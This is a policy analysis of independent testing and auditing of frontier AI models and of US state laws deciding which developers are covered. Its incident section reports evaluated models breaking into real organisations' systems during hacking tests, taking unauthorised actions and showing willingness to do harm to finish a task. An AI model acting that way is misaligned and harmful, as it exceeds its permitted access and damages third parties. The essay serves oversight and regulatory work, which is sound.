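OpenAI and Anthropic nearly tested each other's models again in 2026. The Information broke the story in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Ehsan (2026) then reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had drawn up contracts but dropped the plan for unknown reasons.

Ehsan suggests reasons why a company might back out of mutual testing. A rival that probes a model learns where it breaks and can use its answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. Musk replies that audits of the testers' logs would reveal any copying. Testing also creates a legal risk, because a rival's written warning that a model is dangerous becomes evidence in any later lawsuit if the company releases the model anyway. Musk sees this as an advantage, since "the liability in that case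 would be enormous", but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to avoid hearing the warning. A company that stays out has no such record, so Ehsan concludes that mutual testing would have to be compulsory for everyone.

Companies can already test a rival's public models without the rival's agreement. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran the same simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and two Chinese companies, to find agents that acted against the interests of the people they worked for. This covered more of the market than the 2025 exchange did. But Anthropic, itself a competitor, designed the whole test, and six of the 14 models it named were its own. Companies also can't test a rival's unreleased models this way.

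### Does a regulator need a ranking?

A regulator that wants to know whether each model is safe enough can test it against a fixed standard instead of comparing it with other models. A ranking can't answer that question, because one model will come first even if all of them are dangerous. Showing that a model fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure, while telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate takes 2,300 runs per model. A fixed standard also avoids much of the argument about fairness, because the tester can make a best effort on each model without putting equal effort into all of them.

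Rankings have one statistical advantage over fixed limits, because they can be correct even when the measured failure rates are wrong. If a grader wrongly adds two percentage points to every model's failure rate, the order stays the same, but a model with a true rate of 0.5% appears to fail a 1% limit. Similarly, a 1% failure rate in a test built to provoke failure doesn't mean a 1% rate in ordinary use, though the model that does better in the test may well do better in ordinary use too. A fixed standard therefore needs a test that accurately estimates real failure rates, and for many risks no such test exists yet.

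The burden of proof also matters. If a regulator may block a model only after showing that its failure rate is above the limit, less testing favors the developer. Suppose the limit is 1% and the test has 50 runs. The regulator would need to see at least three failures, and a model with a true rate of 2% would not be blocked about 92% of the time.

If the developer must instead show that its model is below the limit, a short test will often fail a model that is. With 300 runs and no failures allowed, a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time, and one at 0.1% would pass 74% of the time. Allowing one failure in 475 runs is about equally strict towards unsafe models, but the 0.1% model would pass 92% of the time. Developers then have a reason to pay for more testing and to build models well below the limit.

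Comparisons can still help a hospital choose between two suppliers, or help a regulator with few inspectors send them to the worst developer first. For misuse, though, it matters more whether every model meets a minimum standard than which of the well-protected ones is best, since attackers can switch to a less protected model.

Comparisons can also help a regulator set the minimum safety standard. The regulator has no agreed level of acceptable risk to base it on, but if three developers already keep a given failure below 1%, a fourth will find it hard to argue that this can't be done. The regulator would then need to revise the standard regularly, since a developer that has met it has little reason to go further.

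## Who can test every developer, and with what access and independence?

A minimum safety standard protects the public only if somebody can check every developer against it. As far as public information shows, nobody yet tests every developer's models before release. The organisations that test some models differ in who pays them and how much access developers give them.

### The evaluators

Taxpayers fund government institutes such as AISI in the UK and CAISI in the United States. Both have tested unreleased models, mostly by agreement with the developer.

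Non-profits such as METR live mainly on donations. A newer one, AVERI, campaigns for independent audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded it (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). According to The Decoder, AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage calls these employees "people who know where the bodies are buried", so they may well want strict audits, but their donations still tie AVERI to the industry.

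Commercial firms sell testing to developers. Irregular, a start-up in Tel Aviv, has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it lists Google as a customer. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* (2026) adds that investors valued the company at $450 million in 2025.

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer. Anthropic, for example, has arranged for specialists from the consultancy Accenture to monitor its development practices this way. Embedded evaluators can watch the developer make decisions, including those about models it never releases. But they also depend on the developer every day, and it is harder to write a damning report about people they work alongside.

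A tester who takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of testing for one model in 2026, so even a government institute can lose access.

### What each level of access reveals

Developers and testers have not agreed on what counts as adequate access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses three levels of access that other researchers had proposed.

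| Level | What the tester gets | What it helps the tester find | Main security risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black box) | The model's answers and basic documentation | Failures that an ordinary user could cause | Leaked jailbreaks; copying the model by collecting its answers |
| AL2 (grey box) | Also some internal data, fuller documentation and the ability to give the model extra training | Abilities and weaknesses that the answers alone don't show | Someone alters the model or removes its safety training |
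| AL3 (white box) | Also the weights, the training data and the company's internal findings | Why the model behaves as it does | Theft of the model or of the methods behind it |

If a model refuses every question about a dangerous virus, a tester with AL1 access can't tell whether it could answer correctly. With AL2 access, the tester can train the model to stop refusing and ask again. With AL3 access, the tester can also check whether the training data contained the relevant research, and look inside the model for signs that it detected the test.

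The levels mostly describe how far a tester can see into the model and don't cover whether its safeguards have been removed. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra probably needed little more than questions and answers, but it revealed a lot because OpenAI had supplied versions without safeguards. A tester with AL1 access to such a version may learn more about dangerous knowledge than one who can inspect the internals of a heavily filtered product.

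The security risk doesn't rise evenly with the access level either. Hurel and colleagues rate each type of access against several kinds of harm, and the ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest overall, yet AL2 already includes a limited form of it, extra training. Asking questions is among the safest types of access but rates high for jailbreaks. Test results rate high for accidental exposure because they amount to a list of the model's known weaknesses.

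These ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in emphasising the dangers of access. But at least one is real. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

For most questions, it makes sense to start with the least access that could answer them and go deeper if the results are worrying or unclear. This works only if the tester can demand the deeper access, because a developer that could refuse it might do so just when more testing is needed.

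Auditing a whole company requires access to more than its model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how the company divides its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. They recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels as a baseline for frontier AI in general. For the companies closest to the frontier, they want the second level soon, which would give auditors more confidential information and rely less on the company's claims.

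### Walls between rivals' secrets

A tester that covers every developer becomes an attractive target for thieves. Suppose it keeps five developers' weights on one system with a 2% chance of a break-in each year, and a break-in exposes all five models. If it uses five separate systems with the same 2% risk each, the chance of at least one break-in rises to 9.6%, but each break-in exposes only one model. The expected number of stolen models is 0.1 a year in both cases. Separation prevents a single break-in from exposing every model, but it reduces the expected number stolen only if each system is also better protected than the shared one would be.

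People can carry secrets between companies without stealing anything. A tester who learns how Anthropic solved a training problem will still know it when OpenAI later asks for advice. Hurel and colleagues use the term "capability reconstruction" for the general danger that someone learns enough about how a company built a model to build a similar one. A developer that expects this will refuse deep access to any organisation that also works for its rivals.

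The obvious way for a tester to protect each developer's confidential information is to use separate teams. The RUSI report recommends giving people only the information they need, dividing the systems that hold it, screening staff and making passwords expire automatically. It also suggests contract terms that forbid testers to compete with the developer or to collect its model's answers to train another model. Brundage and colleagues would let only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, at the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

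But walls between a tester's teams can also stop it from using what it learned at one company to find or fix flaws at the next, so it has to decide in advance what the teams may share. They should usually share flaws and test methods once the affected developer has had time to respond, but they should not share weights, training data or the details of a company's filters. For example, the team working on one model could hand over a successful jailbreak for use on the others without explaining how the first company's classifiers work. A small group overseeing the teams could compare the scores without seeing the confidential information behind them.

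### How many testers would full coverage take?

The earlier table lists eleven leading developers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, a rate of five major releases a year, but some of the others release less often. If the average is four, there are 44 releases a year to test.

SecureBio spent about three weeks on Astra and examined only biological risk. Suppose each release gets three weeks of testing in four areas at once (biology, hacking, loss of control and safeguards), with four people per area. That takes 16 people, or 48 person-weeks. If a tester works 44 weeks a year, the yearly need is as follows.

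| Coverage | Releases tested | Full-time testers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 4 | 4 |
| The four developers known to allow outside testing before release | 16 | 17 |
| All eleven | 44 | 48 |
| All eleven, with a one-week check for half of the releases | 44 | 32 |

These are averages, and releases don't arrive evenly. With 44 releases a year and three weeks of testing for each, about 2.5 models would be under test at once on average. If release dates were random, the number would exceed five less than 5% of the time. Real releases are probably more clustered than that, since companies like to answer a rival's launch with their own. Capacity to test five models at once would require 80 people at work, or about 95 on the payroll after allowing for leave. Between releases, they could write new tests, which are needed anyway because old questions leak.

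None of this includes audits of the companies themselves, which would require another 20 full-time testers if ten people spent eight weeks a year at each of the eleven developers.

Existing testers fall well short of this. AISI assessed 30 models in two years, according to Hurel and colleagues. That is about a third of the necessary rate. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but several evaluations can cover the same model, so that total doesn't show that CAISI could handle 44 releases a year. AVERI's planned staff of 14 would not fill one of the 16-person teams.

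The money is less of a problem. At $400,000 per person, including computing and secure offices, 95 testers would cost $38 million a year, nearly four times CAISI's allocation of $10 million. But that allocation is about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. This implies a British budget of around $80 million, enough to pay for the testers twice over, although AISI also has other work. Finding the people may be harder, since a government has to compete with AI companies for virologists and hackers who understand language models.

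The estimate depends most on the time spent testing each release. Doubling it to six weeks doubles the average need to 96 testers, while better automation could greatly reduce that number. Full coverage would therefore be a large expense for today's testing organisations but a small one for a government. Several organisations could also share the work.

### When several developers share one tester

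In summer 2026, three developers disclosed that faulty test environments at Irregular had let their models break into real organisations' systems. The tests were hacking exercises against fictional targets, run on models with reduced safeguards. The models were told they had no internet access, but the machines were connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic didn't discover it until late July. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. After a much wider search, Anthropic counted four incidents, all in evaluations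 that the same partner had built.

OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website that happened to have the same name as a fictional target. Irregular found no effects beyond that site's own data. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that a similar incident had occurred, and a spokesperson told the BBC that the cause was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed.

Anthropic shares some of the blame with Irregular. It described a misunderstanding between the two companies and admitted that either could have caught the error by checking the connections and watching the tests more closely. It later also blamed its models' willingness to do harm to complete a task. Irregular stressed that the models had not broken out of a sealed environment and that no problems remained unresolved, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

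The incidents also interrupted safety testing. Irregular paused the affected evaluations of OpenAI's models. Anthropic paused all outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, including those by other testers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had resumed them by the end of August, after asking testers to commit to sealed environments, checks before each evaluation and live monitoring. If a law had required such a test before every release, one faulty set-up could have delayed several developers at once, which would have put pressure on the regulator to waive the test.

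OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an incident at AISI did not involve Irregular, although ITPro wrote that all the incidents revealed so far did. AISI deliberately gave models internet access for a hacking exercise but did not tell them clearly how they could use it. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic then took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. AISI's monitoring detected the activity three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained it within about an hour. A public tester can therefore make serious mistakes too, but good monitoring kept this one from lasting for months.

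A single tester can give every developer's models the same questions, tools and grader, which removes many of the differences that make scores hard to compare. But if the grader misses a kind of danger, the tester will overlook it in every model, and the results will look reassuring because they are consistent.

A second tester could repeat a fifth of the 44 tests, or about nine a year. If each repeat had a 50% chance of exposing a fault that affects every test, nine independent repeats would almost certainly expose it within the year. The second tester would need its own equipment and methods, because tests run in an environment rented from the first tester would have the same faults.

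### Who the tester answers to

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

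In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. It had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. It had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

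Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It would benefit from both, since its budget is only $10 million a year. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders cannot check while the centre publishes nothing.

Political control of testing becomes more dangerous as more developers are covered. An official who controls the tests of every developer could go easy on a friendly company and delay one that criticises the government. Publishing the methods and results for all developers would make favouritism easier to spot, because outsiders could see whether similar models had received similar treatment. Britain's AISI is also part of a government department, so it needs the same protection.

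Private auditors face pressure from their customers instead. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, or replace a strict one next year. Suppose each auditor is honest but has a 30% chance of passing a doubtful model. If the developer secretly tries five auditors, whose judgements are independent, and publishes the best result, it has an 83% chance of getting a pass.

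### Remedies and their costs

Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping around. They also propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The AI version would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

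These measures cost more than the audits alone. The new body would have to recruit experts on frontier models from the same small pool as the auditors and developers do, and cooling-off periods would shrink that pool further. Audits also become more expensive at higher assurance levels, because the auditor checks more and takes less on trust. If only some developers take part, only the careful ones pay these costs, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want wide participation.

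Even with disclosure and accreditation, the developer still pays the auditor. A common fund would end that direct payment. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry-funded body under government supervision, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers. It could pay market wages, which a government agency usually can't. If eleven developers equally shared the $38 million estimated above, each would pay about $3.5 million a year. However, every member company would have a seat on the board, so the developers could try to weaken the rules together instead of one at a time. The proposal relies on independent directors and the supervising agency to stop them.

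The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants testing done without any of the developers' money. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises a federal testing scheme in which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard for hacking ability and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert who could catch a mistake. The group would assign the assessment to research centres that the government funds but doesn't run directly, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and leave the final decision to federal agencies.

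These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, so the group considers the extra cost manageable. The extra time may be a bigger problem, because the scheme gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to selected partners. If the assessment took three weeks, the agencies would have nine days left to read it, ask questions and decide. The centres would also be less independent of the government than of the developers, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them.

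## How do laws decide which developers are covered?

By early December 2026, three US states had passed laws for frontier developers. All three laws use the same two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations of training compute for a model and $500 million in yearly revenue for a company. A developer above both thresholds has many duties, and one above only the compute threshold has a few. A developer below the compute threshold has none, however capable its models are.

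### What a law can measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, this takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million.

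A developer can calculate a model's training compute before it starts training, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. A compute threshold covers anyone who trains a very large model, even a company with no product, but it misses models that are capable for other reasons. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that could beat many frontier models at coding because it had been trained to reason before answering. They think it almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that also used 10²⁶ operations and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September.

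A fixed compute threshold also covers more developers each year as computing gets cheaper. Once the cost of 10²⁶ operations has halved twice, from $140 million to $35 million, many more companies can cross the threshold with models far behind the frontier. SB 1047 addressed this by also requiring a training cost of at least $100 million. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics still worried that the bill would eventually cover routine work while missing small models trained by more efficient methods.

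Developers near the threshold can dispute which computation counts toward it. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training text. It exceeds the threshold only if generating the text counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions of this kind, such as whether to count a failed run twice when the developer restarts it, and warn that two states with the same threshold could answer them differently.

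Revenue measures the company instead of the model. Accountants already check it, and it shows roughly who can afford to comply. But money from investors isn't revenue, so a start-up with billions in funding and no sales falls below any revenue threshold. A law that uses the previous calendar year's revenue also treats a company as small throughout the year in which its sales jump from $100 million to $2 billion. A threshold based on research spending would cover both companies sooner, although a firm could try to stay under it by booking some of its AI research as something else.

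A trigger based on measured capability is closest to what the public cares about. It would catch a small, efficient model, and it wouldn't need updating each time training got cheaper. But somebody would have to test a model to find out whether the law requires tests, and a developer that wants to stay outside the law could test half-heartedly. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a trigger would reward developers for not looking into their models' dangerous properties. An independent tester would remove that incentive, but it would need access to companies that the law didn't yet bind. OpenAI nevertheless wants Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The European Union uses both compute and capability, setting a compute threshold of 10²⁵ and allowing models below it to be designated by capability,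 as Third Way explains.

Covering developers based on their number of users suits everyday harms such as bad medical advice, but not weapons or hacking, where a single user can do the damage. This criterion also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, and nobody can count the users of an open-weight model once copies are circulating. A company could keep its count low by selling only to other businesses, which then serve the public.

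The simplest test is whether the law names the developer. A legislature could list today's eleven leading developers, and nobody would need to calculate anything. But the list would not cover a twelfth until somebody amended it, and a listed company might escape the law by moving its work to a new company. Whoever keeps the list could also leave out a friendly company or add one that criticizes the government.

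### California, New York and Illinois

California passed the first of the three laws, SB 53, in September 2025, and it is the only one already in force. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning (extra training on a finished model) and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

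An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A laboratory with no sales therefore counts as large if a rich company owns it, but not if that company holds a minority stake without control.

Affiliates count only towards revenue, not compute, which may leave a gap. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and gives it to a sister company, which adds another 6 × 10²⁵. The model exceeds the compute threshold, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which should close the gap. SB 53 has no such definition, though a court might still treat the two companies as one developer.

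Every frontier developer in California must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially changed model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks that the model carries out without human supervision, or the model's escape from control.

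Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They have to summarise their risk assessments in their release reports, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. They must describe their approach to outside testing, but the law doesn't require them to commission any.

Under SB 53, a developer assessing catastrophic risk may ignore information only if people can already get it in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". It therefore can't dismiss a danger just because a competitor's model already supplies the same information. However, the law sets no minimum level of safeguards, and it doesn't forbid a framework that lets a developer do less when its competitors do less.

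New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's thresholds and most of its wording, but requires faster incident reports and a more detailed framework. It also makes large developers register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and share its running costs. The office can write further rules, so New York can ask for more information without passing another law.

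Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with the first state law to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Both parties supported it, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
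| Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $500 million in revenue, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, for large developers |
| Registration and fees | No | Large developers | Large developers |
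| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law, which includes following its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result, but the developer chooses the auditor. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

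None of the three laws bases coverage on where a company has its headquarters or limits the revenue test to sales in the United States. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Illinois requires large developers to register on much the same condition, while SB 53 has no territorial clause. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to comply with the strictest common standard everywhere, which could make the three state laws function something like a national one.

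The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $36.5 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 15 minutes. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and all three penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must still report incidents, but those clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

New York's original version was tougher. The amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test and lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final law also lacks the independent audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

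### Proposals for testing and auditing

A pending Massachusetts bill includes a provision on independent testing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts the bill among several that are converging on published safety frameworks. Testing would measure what a model can do, which even Illinois's compliance audit doesn't.

California is further along with auditing. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua reports that from that date, unregistered people will be barred from carrying out audits covered by the law. Both laws regulate auditors, and would matter much more if another law required developers to hire them.

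Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a new California bill, the ASSURE Act (AB 1), on December 7, 2026. It would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. It would also place outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses the bill and thinks it brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been, though he expects its authors to fix some technical problems.

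Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, goes much further. As Mowshowitz describes it, the bill would limit the share of computing power a company may spend on AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and require a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. The state could also limit how quickly capabilities advance. Mowshowitz supports this bill too, but writes that a year earlier he would have worried too much about the state carrying it out badly.

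### Four invented developers

Here is how the three enacted laws would apply to four imaginary companies once all their provisions are in force.

| Developer | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US laboratory: 5 × 10²⁶ operations, $20 billion revenue | All duties | All duties, including registration | All duties, including registration and audit |
| Start-up: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $30 million revenue | Basic duties, no fines | Basic duties, no fines | Basic duties, no fines |
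| Fine-tuner: adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations to another company's model, $2 billion revenue | None | None | Probably none |
| Foreign laboratory: 6 × 10²⁵ operations, $1 billion revenue, open weights | None | None | None |

The laws clearly cover a large laboratory. A start-up might have an equally dangerous model, but it can release that model without publishing a safety framework or a risk assessment. Its basic report would include the languages the model supports, but not whether the model helps with biological weapons. In California and Illinois, the start-up's safety staff would at least be protected if they reported a serious danger.

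The fine-tuner falls outside the laws because of how they define a developer. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the altered version is still a frontier model. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to a person who has personally used enough compute to cross the threshold, and the fine-tuner has used 2% of that. Illinois's definition is worded slightly differently, which leaves a little more room for argument. The original developer remains responsible for the model it released, but nobody has to publish anything about the altered version, even if the fine-tuner has trained away its refusals.

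The foreign laboratory falls outside these states' laws because it uses too little compute, not because it is foreign. If it crossed the compute threshold, New York's law would apply as soon as somebody ran the model in the state, and the laboratory's worldwide revenue would make it a large developer. Below the threshold, it has no obligations under these laws, even if its model matches what the best closed models could do six months earlier and anyone can download it.

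An earlier version of the RAISE Act might have covered this foreign laboratory if it had distilled its model from the answers of a frontier model. That version's definition of a frontier model, as summarised on JD Supra, included models built this way, although the laboratory would still have needed to meet the separate test for a large developer. The amended law has no provision for distilled models.

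So the three laws fully cover one of the four companies in this example. The two they miss may well matter most for misuse, since an attacker turned away by the large laboratory could use the fine-tuner's version or download the foreign model. SB 53's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

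From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review every year the definitions that determine which developers are covered. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

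### Models that never leave the company

A law that applies only after a model is released can miss a developer's most capable model, which the company may first use internally for months to write code or do research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines this problem in American and European rules from 2025. It finds that unclear definitions may leave internal systems outside the rules, and that assessments at fixed times miss later changes to those systems. Regulators also often know too little about what a company is running to notice a problem.

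SB 53 partly covers models that are used only inside the company. Its definition of a frontier developer applies as soon as training begins, and a large developer's framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But a developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. It can therefore use a model internally for a year without the public learning that the model exists.

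The state learns somewhat more, because large developers must send it confidential summaries of their assessments of internal risk every three months. A developer that updates its model every week goes through about 13 versions between summaries. California lets the developer set a different schedule if it is reasonable, whereas New York's office has to agree to one. A start-up above the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue doesn't have to send summaries.

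Incident reports don't fill the gap either. In most cases the law counts an incident as critical only if somebody is hurt or a catastrophic risk has materialised. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if it fell under that exception. A developer may therefore never have to tell the state about a break-in that shows how a worse one could happen.

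### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose solving several of these problems by regulating large companies instead of particular models. As an example, they suggest a law covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would have to manage the risks of all its activities. Ball has since worked for the White House and then joined OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

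Some of the dangers they describe aren't properties of any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models as a team, each far below the compute threshold. In another of their examples, two models at the same company could each be fairly safe alone but dangerous together, because one is a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weaker model that has it.

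One argument for regulating frontier AI developers as institutions draws on banking, where the law takes this approach because products change quickly and a failure of management can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, what a drug maker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. An AI company keeps changing its models and filters after release, so in this respect it is closer to a bank than to a drug maker.

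Company-wide rules would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. A developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capability it has found in anything it is training, storing or selling. It would file an extra report before any decision likely to raise the risk substantially, whether or not it called the result a new model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that companies could evade coverage by dividing their spending among several legal entities. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be conspicuous because only a handful of firms can plausibly claim to be at the frontier. This answer seems good for American companies but less convincing for a private company abroad, because an American regulator may have no reliable way to check its research spending.

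They are more troubled by another objection, that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well below the spending threshold. They reply that the biggest developers will still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, and that society should invest heavily in defences against the risks from other developers. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the developers behind the frontier.

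Of the four invented developers, the large laboratory would presumably exceed the $1 billion threshold. The start-up's training run costs about $280 million at the prices assumed earlier. If it spends another $560 million on staff and experiments, its total is $840 million and the law would no longer cover it. The fine-tuner and the foreign laboratory would probably remain outside the law too. A spending test would therefore cover more of what happens inside the largest companies, but fewer companies than the state laws do.

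The state laws already mix model-based and company-based rules. A model's compute determines whether a company is covered, the company's revenue determines how much it has to do, and many of the duties apply to the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step. A law would cover more companies if they had to meet either of two thresholds rather than both. For example, a law that applied to any company above 10²⁶ operations or above $1 billion in research spending would include the start-up and a rich company that worked only with small models, whereas requiring both thresholds would exclude them.

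### Compliance costs and regulatory capture

When a law covers more developers, more companies have to pay to comply. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, argue that California, New York, Illinois and Colorado are imposing costly rules on the whole country. Xinhua reports a narrower complaint about California's auditing laws from the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, which feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

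Fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. Suppose writing a framework, assessing risks and paying an auditor costs $5 million a year, whatever the company's size. That is 0.025% of the large laboratory's $20 billion revenue but 17% of the start-up's $30 million. If the start-up had to pay it, investors might prefer to back an established company, and the market would have fewer competitors.

Comparing the burden with revenue exaggerates it, though, because the start-up has just spent about $280 million on one training run, and $5 million is less than 2% of that. A company that can afford to cross the compute line can generally afford to write down how it manages the risks. Unless legislators raise the line, this argument will weaken as computing gets cheaper and smaller companies cross it.

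Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for federal legislation "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. A leading company might ask for strict rules because it can meet them easily and its smaller rivals can't.

Some evidence fits the charge. SB 53 requires a practice that, according to its own findings, the major developers had already adopted, so it probably required little change from them. OpenAI supported both of California's auditing laws. But the state laws give a small newcomer far fewer duties than an established company, which would be a poor way to keep newcomers out. They also don't require anyone to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The charge is stronger against a scheme of licences or limits on progress, because a company that is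 already ahead would gain if everyone else had to wait.

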